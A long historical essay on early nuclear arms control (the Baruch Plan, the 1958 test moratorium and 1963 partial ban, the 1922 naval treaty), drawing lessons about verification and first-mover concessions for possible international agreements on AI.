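In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Roosevelt came away from their meeting suspecting that Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr thought he had made a good impression. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

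Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had more influence. In September 1944 he and James Conant, the president of Harvard, warned the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors and exchange information about their raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last step.

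Stalin agreed in December 1945 that the UN should study the problem, and a month later the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. At Soviet insistence, the commission answered to the Security Council on questions of security. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto the council's decisions.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

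Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department, to prepare an American position. The committee took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, taught the other consultants how a bomb works and wrote most of their report, which came out in March 1946.

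The consultants began by noting that making fuel for a power station involves mostly the same steps as making explosive for a bomb. If each country ran its own plants and only promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to follow uranium from the mine onwards and judge the intention behind every operation. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, lists their other objections. Inspection would require many experts, and good scientists would not want to do police work. Foreign inspectors would annoy Americans as much as anyone else. Countries that suspected one another of cheating would also have a reason to cheat too.

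They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, should own and run everything dangerous: the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium isotopes and the reactors that made plutonium. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the agreement whatever it meant to do with the ore, so nobody would have to prove intent, and other countries would be warned long before there was a bomb. The Authority would also do its own weapons research, partly to attract able scientists and partly to recognise new ways of cheating.

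The consultants also wanted the Authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a great head start in building bombs.

The weakest part of the report was its reliance on denaturing. Oppenheimer believed that adding another isotope to nuclear fuel could make it useless as an explosive but still usable in power stations, which governments could then safely run themselves. The report admitted that a country could remove the additive with enough effort. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, soon attacked the idea, and denaturing has never worked. The report also left open whether the existing American bombs should be given to the UN or dismantled.

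### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch as the American delegate largely because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he put in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. Baruch, who was 75, refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, and he picked his team mostly from banking.

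Baruch kept the Authority but reduced what it would own. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, so mines could remain privately or nationally owned under the Authority's "dominion", with licences and inspection. This brought back much of the inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid. Acheson warned Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, but Hancock disagreed.

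Baruch also added punishment for violations, which was to be "immediate, swift, and sure" and might include atomic attack. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought the dispute over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the council voted. By the same reasoning, a veto could not have protected the Soviet Union from an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch trapped himself by telling the American public that removing the veto was essential.

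Baruch's plan also called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, but did not require the United States to disclose equivalent information at that stage.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the making and use of atomic weapons. All existing bombs, which were all American, would have to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Governments would punish violators under their own laws. One committee would consider how to share scientific information and another how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, considered this a set of principles rather than a plan, and deliberately vague about control.

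| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them, mines included | The Authority owns or manages them, but mines can stay in other hands | Governments keep them |
| Checking compliance | Unauthorised possession is a breach, so inspection can be limited | Licences and inspection, with free access for inspectors | A committee works it out |
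| Violators | Early warning gives other states time to respond | Sanctions that no state can veto | National courts, with the Security Council veto intact |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up once the control system is working | Destroyed within three months |

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in part, and said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. A committee of scientists reported in October that it had found no technical reason why control should be impossible. The Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because most of the information had come from the Americans.

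At the end of December the commission approved a report that mostly followed the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority could not carry out the plan without Soviet agreement, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. The result is unlikely to have reassured Soviet officials, who already regarded the UN as an American instrument, about giving up their formal veto.

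The talks continued for nearly three years after Baruch resigned, largely because no government wanted to be blamed for ending them. The General Assembly suspended them in November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

### The problem of who gives up what first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. The reason is clear if one imagines each plan breaking down halfway.

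Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would first have revealed its mines, laboratories and plants. If the Americans had then withdrawn, they would still have had their bombs and would have known how far the Soviet programme had got and where its sites were. The Soviet Union would have gained some scientific information and lost its secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs during most of the process.

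Wallace raised the same objection with Truman. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, which held bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world, was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately" and would then decide whether to continue the game.

Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had agreed how to look for Soviet ones. If Soviet scientists had kept working in secret, the United States might have faced a nuclear-armed rival without a bomb of its own. It would still have had its expertise and factories, so it could have started again, but only if it had discovered the cheating in time.

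Smaller steps would have reduced what each side risked at any moment. For example, the Americans might have stopped making bombs while the Soviet Union opened a few mines to foreign inspectors. But the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have made the concession that couldn't be reversed. The United States could have restarted production, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't have hidden the mines again once inspectors had mapped them.

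Each concession would also have left the side making it more vulnerable. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, and American planners were counting on the bomb to make up for the army they no longer had in Europe. Soviet secrecy hid the devastation the war had caused. The historian Adam Ulam, in a passage that Wu quotes, thought Soviet leaders feared exposure of that weakness more than exposure of the police state.

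The Soviets also had reason to fear attack. Several American generals favoured striking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, argued for threatening war. Truman's government did not adopt the idea, partly because Americans were tired of war and partly because the air force had few bombs and did not know where to aim them. The survey that Baruch wanted would have provided much of the targeting information the air force lacked.

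This is an example of what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can leave the other open to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their survival.

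American law added to Soviet doubts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed during the negotiations, forbade the government to share information with other countries even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act allowed a future treaty to override it, so a bargain was still possible, but the Soviet Union would have to rely on Congress as well as on Truman.

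### What each side believed about the monopoly

The leader in a race has good reason to trade its lead for a binding agreement if it expects to be overtaken soon, but it can wait if it expects to stay ahead for decades. In 1945 the American government had estimates to support either course. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves usually said twenty.

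Groves thought Soviet industry was too primitive to build a bomb soon, and in 1948 he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He was also confident because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium for the United States and its allies. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. He assumed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and would need a revolution in extraction to use it.

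Groves would not discuss the uranium purchases, so nobody without access to that secret could test his argument that the American monopoly would last a long time. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he used secrecy rules to keep scientists who disagreed with him out of the debate. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves, and the public trusted the forecast too, assuming that the man with the most secrets must know best. A rougher calculation, which Zaidi and Dafoe credit to the researcher Carl Shulman, would have been a better guide. Soviet national income in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union could afford a bomb if it wanted one badly enough.

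Officials also overestimated the American lead in bombs. In January 1946 war planners called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

Stalin was also confident, because he had committed himself in August 1945 to building a bomb and thought he could catch up or rely on his much larger army in the meantime. Both governments therefore expected to gain by waiting and felt little pressure to accept terms they disliked.

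The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, about when Bush and Conant had expected, but it surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

### What espionage did to the belief

In February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the press revealed that Soviet spies in Canada had been stealing atomic information. The news seems to have had nearly the opposite of its logical effect, which would have been to make Americans expect their atomic monopoly to end sooner and therefore find an agreement more attractive.

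Most Americans believed that there was an "atomic secret", something like a formula, that would let any country build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret, even though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. The spy scandal made them want to guard it more closely. Support for international control fell among the public and in Congress, and some scientists grew quieter when they heard that the House Un-American Activities Committee might investigate them. Groves may have leaked the story, although some historians suspect the FBI. He later played down the importance of the spying.

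The scandal damaged trust in the Soviet Union far more than it damaged confidence in the American lead. Historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Katherine Sibley thinks Soviet espionage undermined trust between the two governments, while Gregg Herken doubts it had much effect.

Nobody knows how many months espionage saved the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, certainly passed on useful information. The weapons scientist Herbert York, whom Wu quotes, at first assumed that espionage explained the Soviet success, but became less sure after seeing what Soviet engineers could do in other fields. He added that any task is easier once somebody has shown it is possible. The Americans had also published a good deal themselves. In August 1945 Groves approved the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb,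 believing it would be of little use abroad. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

### Whether the offers were sincere

Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report thought it could work. Truman's sincerity is less clear. He was attracted to international control in early 1946, but by mid-year he had decided that concessions would not stop an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. From then on, his administration negotiated mainly for propaganda.

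Historians now think that Baruch was weakly committed to international control, if at all. Shane Maddock, who judges the plan most harshly, considers the possibility that it was propaganda from the start. A milder reading is that Baruch offered as much as he thought safe and was content to see the offer fail, since failure would leave the United States far ahead. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis supports the sceptics up to a point. In Summerscales (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*, he calls the plan a "long shot" and says people generally expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspectors and sanctions it could not veto. If American officials shared that expectation, they had little to lose by making the offer.

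The Soviet offer seems no more sincere. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Soviet leaders did not expect the Americans to accept it and wanted to embarrass them, and perhaps to learn more about their programme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was an interested party, but his recollection fits what historians know of Stalin's decisions in 1945. Historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, so any confident verdict on Soviet motives is risky.

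Oppenheimer blamed both sides. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure of international control, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of working through UN committees. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer saw Baruch's plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

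### Whether any version could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each nearly enough to make the talks fail. Better-informed officials and a more patient negotiator would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if circumstances in 1946 had been very different. Stalin might have died the previous autumn, and his successors might have accepted a junior place in the world. The two countries might have had fewer disputes over Europe and Asia, or leaders who planned decades ahead. They might have been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, making a symmetrical bargain easier to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe also include a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, though that would have been disarmament by force.

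Summerscales views the Acheson-Lilienthal report more favorably. He describes it as relying on trust, whereas Baruch relied on enforcement, and says the Soviets had shown cautious interest in it. But like Baruch's plan, the report left giving up the American bombs until last, and Gromyko objected to international ownership as strongly as to inspection. Dropping Baruch's changes would have removed the dispute over the veto without settling which side had to act first.

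Even a signed agreement might not have lasted. The distinction between safe and dangerous activities depended on denaturing, which did not work. Prospectors also found uranium in many unexpected places, and by the 1950s international ownership of the mines was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects nuclear activities but does not own them. Later nuclear agreements, beginning with the test moratorium of 1958, were much more limited than Baruch's plan.

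Zaidi and Dafoe say that failure was close to inevitable, which is in some tension with their warning that 1946 is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. The record supports the first claim well with Stalin in power. It provides less evidence of how a less suspicious Soviet leader would have responded to a better offer, because nobody made such an offer.

### Lessons that depend on 1946

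Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study with AI in mind, and they draw lessons from how people behaved during the episode rather than from its outcome. Their most hopeful lesson is that radical ideas that would normally sound naive can become official policy if a technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Hard-headed officials may support such ideas too, though often for tactical reasons and seldom for long. Stimson and Byrnes took up international control as they were losing office or influence, so Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reformers look for allies among officials who are about to leave.

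This lesson depends the most on the circumstances of 1946. The public had just seen photographs of two ruined cities, a world war had discredited the old diplomacy, and governments were already building new institutions such as the UN. The dangers of AI are harder to picture, and they may not cause a disaster like Hiroshima before governments have to decide how to control them.

Secrecy distorts the judgement of the government that keeps it. Groves's forecast went unchallenged for years, and planners who needed to know the size of the arsenal could not find out. Such tight control was possible because one general ran a single state programme. By contrast, private companies develop most AI, and researchers publish much of the science. But because labs have unreleased models, officials could again depend on a few insiders to judge how large the lead is.

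Politicians followed public opinion. Public pressure pushed Truman to commit to international control before Byrnes had asked the Soviet Union for anything in return, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks gave up a bargaining advantage. A few months later, fear of spies pushed Truman the other way. In October 1945, only 17% of Americans wanted the Security Council to control atomic energy, but 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb. People who like the idea of restraint may still reject the institutions it requires, and this does not seem specific to 1946.

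Scientists made possible the most serious proposal for international control, and they judged the Soviet programme more accurately than Groves did. But they were wrong about denaturing and bad at politics. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting and kept him at a distance. Many other scientists spent 1946 fighting over who would control atomic energy at home, which left them little time for the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe want experts to have a central part in policy and to learn how policy is made. AI researchers may have more trouble being believed, because many of them work for the companies that an agreement would restrain.

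The problem of who gives up what first will return in any plan for international control of AI, and two differences between AI and nuclear weapons could make it worse. Inspectors can monitor uranium and test explosions more easily than they can monitor software. Also, a country with enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more, so a laggard in nuclear weapons can become reasonably safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point in AI. If they are right, a leader that stopped would be giving up more than the United States offered to in 1946, and a laggard that agreed to stay behind would be taking a greater risk.

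## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the partial ban of 1963

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors. This halt, known as a moratorium, was a pause with time limits instead of conditions for ending it. It is the closest precedent for a voluntary halt between rivals, such as the pauses AI companies have announced. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, and the other two soon followed. In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground.

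### Why three governments stopped without a treaty

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers expected. Its fallout, or radioactive dust, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists were also finding radioactive strontium in food. By 1957, 63% of Americans wanted a test ban, up from 20% in 1954, and more than 9,000 scientists signed a petition organised by the chemist Linus Pauling.

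Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified documents to trace the argument over nuclear testing inside the American government. President Eisenhower had wanted to stop testing since 1954, partly because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, insisted that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead.

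At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, led by Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower (1958) called this "peculiar", since the Soviets had just finished an intense series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. But the announcement put him under pressure to respond, and he proposed that scientists from both sides first work out whether anyone could police a ban.

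The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower stressed that the Soviet experts agreed. He offered to stop US tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

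All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, and the world total for 1958 reached 116 tests, more than double the year before. The Soviet Union tested after the talks had opened, as Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The United States kept to the pause anyway, and none of the three tested in 1959 or 1960.

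### What each side expected to lose

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which reproduces figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 196 American tests and 83 Soviet ones by the end of 1958. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that a ban would leave the country ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, and that the main loss would be in small, light bombs, which still needed work. Edward Teller, who directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, wanted to keep testing for that reason.

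A test ban would lock in the Soviet Union's inferiority in warhead design, but it might keep other countries from getting the bomb. State Department analysts thought Moscow saw a ban as a way to do this without giving up much, and as an excuse for refusing nuclear weapons to China. Britain was afraid of stopping tests before its weapons were good enough, so Eisenhower agreed to give it American design information.

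A leader can therefore gain from a freeze, because the follower loses its chance to catch up. Whether officials see it that way depends on whether they think their lead will last without further work. Bethe and the Pentagon were judging the same arsenal, but Bethe thought the American lead would last and the Pentagon disagreed.

### How the pause ended

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said it would hold off voluntarily while talks continued. After that, the pause lasted mainly because no government wanted to be blamed for ending it. The threat of public disapproval acted as a penalty for resuming tests, and players in a prisoner's dilemma need such a penalty to keep cooperating.

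John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, faced growing pressure to test. Some officers suspected the Soviets of testing secretly, and the director of the CIA said that detecting a small explosion would be a "matter of luck". A scientific panel found no urgent need to resume, but Kennedy told his advisers in early August that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", and that the difficulty was how the United Nations would react.

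Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, removed that difficulty when he announced on 31 August, during a crisis over West Berlin, that the Soviet Union would test again. It did so the next day. A Soviet diplomat said the decision was a response to Kennedy's military build-up and the more advanced American weapons programme. American officials thought the Soviets also wanted to intimidate the West and to develop lighter warheads that needed less nuclear material.

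Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests on 3 September. Two days later Kennedy learned of a third Soviet explosion and ordered underground testing. "What choice did we have?" he asked afterwards. The first American test, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, and in April 1962 the United States resumed atmospheric testing. SIPRI's figures for 1961 and 1962 total 138 Soviet tests and 106 American ones.

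Whether Khrushchev broke a promise is less clear. Eisenhower had announced that his own pledge had expired. Pauling (1962), in his *Letter from Linus Pauling to Ambassador Arthur H. Dean*, disputed the claim by Dean, the American negotiator, that the Soviets had violated pledges on testing. But the Soviets had certainly prepared a large series of tests during the talks, since they could not have carried out three nuclear tests in five days without advance preparation.

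### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so seismometers all around it first record a push. Most earthquakes happen when rock slips along a fault, which pushes the ground towards some seismometers and pulls it away from others. A clear pull at one station is therefore good evidence of an earthquake. Time magazine reported that stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected the ground's "first motion" from a five-kiloton American test in New Mexico.

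Background vibration in the ground can hide the first motion of a weak signal. If only a few stations record an event and all of them register a push, they may have missed the directions in which an earthquake pulled. Seismologists could therefore identify many events as earthquakes, but others could have been either earthquakes or explosions, and this uncertain group grew quickly as the size of the events fell.

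The experts at Geneva had worked largely from one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the physicist James Fisk considered the data from these tests much more reliable. The new data suggested that bombs were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and American scientists announced this in January 1959. The Soviet delegation called it a diversion. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, admitted privately that it would look like a breach of faith.

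The Americans were partly wrong, because the Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The Soviets and some Air Force scientists questioned the figures, but the work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for years. General Groves's forecast of a long atomic monopoly had gone uncorrected for much the same reason.

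Critics of a ban also found that a country could, in theory, disguise a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which greatly reduces the shaking of the surrounding rock. This effect, called decoupling, could make a 100-kiloton test look like half a kiloton. But hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, and one of Eisenhower's advisers thought digging it almost impossible. In July 1959 the president's science adviser calculated that checking every Soviet event down to half a kiloton would require about 1,715 inspections a year. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control.

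### How many inspections

Inspecting only some suspicious events could still deter a government from cheating if it ran a serious risk of exposure. Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Twelve inspections have a 69% chance of including at least one of the tests, eight have a 52% chance and three have a 23% chance. Good intelligence would improve these illustrative odds, but inspectors who reached the right place might still find nothing, which one American scientist at the talks thought likely.

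At first the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed yearly number instead, so that inspections would not need a vote, and added that "no large number would be necessary". In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted on condition that both sides also refrained from these smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them. Eisenhower agreed to refrain for a year. The two sides left the number of inspections and the length of the pause in smaller tests to a summit in Paris, but on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

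| Date | Yearly inspections the US and Britain wanted | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with 5 as a private minimum | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained the Western figures. The Americans wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such events a year, which gave twelve inspections, and American scientists estimated up to 100, which gave twenty. The Vela research programme then found fewer confusing earthquakes than expected, so the Americans lowered their demand. Dean thought two or three inspections were too few, because the West could never let itself run out and so would really have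 only one to use.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, believing Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean was defending his own conduct, but his interpreter supported his account. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he was allowing it only to reach an agreement.

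That answer explains why the two sides could not simply agree on four or five inspections. The Americans were choosing a sample size, while Khrushchev was deciding how large a political favour to do them. He also thought inspectors would be spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs Khrushchev added that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was, which Soviet leaders had also feared in 1946. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, because the sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

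### Limiting only what can be checked

The alternative was to ban only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Explosions in the air release radioactive debris that drifts across borders and sound waves that travel a long way. American acoustic sensors had picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost immediately. Sound also travels well through water, which helps in detecting underwater tests. Detection in space was less certain. The Geneva experts had not considered it practical, though ground-based methods were improving by 1960. None of these methods required foreigners to enter the Soviet Union, so the partial ban avoided the dispute over access that had helped to defeat both the Baruch Plan and a complete ban.

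The United States had offered partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Kennedy that under a partial ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He thought a complete ban would favour America too. The Soviets had refused to exempt underground tests, and Macmillan had worried in 1959 that permitting any tests would give new nuclear powers a loophole.

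If a treaty limits only what can be checked, the parties may move the activity to where nobody can check it. Such a limit also needs a boundary that outsiders can observe. The surface of the ground was an unusually good boundary because a test above it was easy to detect. A 20-kiloton limit on underground tests would have been harder to enforce, because seismologists would have had to judge how strong an explosion was as well as whether it had happened.

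### Fallout, Cuba and China

A partial ban removed most of what the public was protesting about. People were frightened by strontium in milk, and the underground tests that the ban still allowed put very little into the air if the explosion was contained. Kennedy was aware of the politics, and in April 1962 he wanted a test that might produce a mushroom cloud over Nevada moved to the end of the series, perhaps so that fewer people would notice it. Khrushchev believed that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would satisfy world opinion.

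In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December that, now that the crisis was over, they could solve the "far simpler question" of tests. But the crisis did not make inspection acceptable. Talks failed in January 1963, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. The main change was that the leaders had a stronger wish for some agreement. After exchanging secret letters with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech on 10 June and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by a president since Roosevelt.

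China gave both governments another motive for a treaty. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and hoped a treaty would isolate China, which was working on a bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with Beijing, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to embarrass the Chinese by showing that they refused to cooperate. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Harriman arrived in Moscow two weeks later, and the negotiators had a text within days.

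Kennedy still had to win over the Senate and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its monitoring. The government also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, a programme that lasted until 1993 and cost at least 1.6 billion dollars. The treaty allowed a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

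### What the treaty changed

The three original parties have never openly broken the ban on atmospheric tests, but they tested more often after it than before. By SIPRI's figures, they averaged about 31 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992.

| Country | In the atmosphere or under water, to 1963 | The same, from 1964 | Underground, to 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
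|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) gives almost the same totals, with 215 American tests in the atmosphere instead of 217.

France and China regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and did not sign. Kennedy hinted that he might help France with its weapons if it gave up atmospheric testing, but President de Gaulle refused any help that came with conditions. American arms control officials had hoped the ban would press both countries to stop early, but France tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, about a year after the treaty took effect, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Together, these French and Chinese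 tests totaled 69 explosions, compared with 457 by the three signatories before 1964, so most of the fallout problem went away even though France and China did not join.

Some American and Soviet underground tests violated the treaty by spreading radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly over these violations. This tolerance may have protected the treaty, since the leaks were accidents and gave neither side an advantage.

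The 1963 treaty did little to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits it with slowing their spread, because underground tests cost much more. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has not entered into force, but the United States has not tested since 1992, and Russia has not tested since the Soviet era.

### Did the pause fail?

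There is a strong case that the moratorium was a failure. It produced no inspections and was followed by more tests in two years than in any earlier two-year period. It may also have weakened the Western bargaining position. While it lasted, the Soviet Union had what it wanted, a halt to testing without foreigners on its soil, and so had little reason to make concessions for a treaty. In 1959 Christian Herter, who followed Dulles as secretary of state, made this complaint about a British plan to extend the halt, saying the West would "get nothing in return".

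The moratorium arguably prepared the treaty. Scientists and diplomats spent the pause working out what instruments could detect, and the proposal to ban only atmospheric tests appeared in April 1959, within six months of the start. In *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test*, Press, a seismologist on the American delegation, describes scientists trying to lay a foundation for the diplomats. When Khrushchev changed his mind in 1963, the United States and Britain already had a draft, which they had presented in August 1962.

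But preparation alone was not enough, since Moscow had been refusing a partial ban for four years. After the pause collapsed, renewed testing brought back the fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet break with China followed. These events probably explain why the treaty was signed when it was, though its text probably came from work done during the pause.

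## Limits between unequal rivals in 1922 and 1972

The test bans set the same rule for every signatory. Limits on numbers of weapons are harder to agree on when one side has more, because a treaty must either preserve the difference or reduce it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 preserved it, fixing the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one on missile launchers and one on defences against missiles. In both negotiations, governments bargained over what they thought a rival could build as well as what it already had.

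### The 5:5:3 ratio

Capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, were the most powerful weapons of their day. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that nobody build capital ships for ten years. The United States would scrap 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, counting ships that were unfinished or only planned. The remaining American, British and Japanese fleets would be in the ratio 10:10:6.

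This was roughly the existing balance. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985), Hughes thought that demands would never stop rising if each country argued from its own needs. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls the offer an "anchor" because it became the standard for the rest of the bargaining.

Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these limits:

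| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
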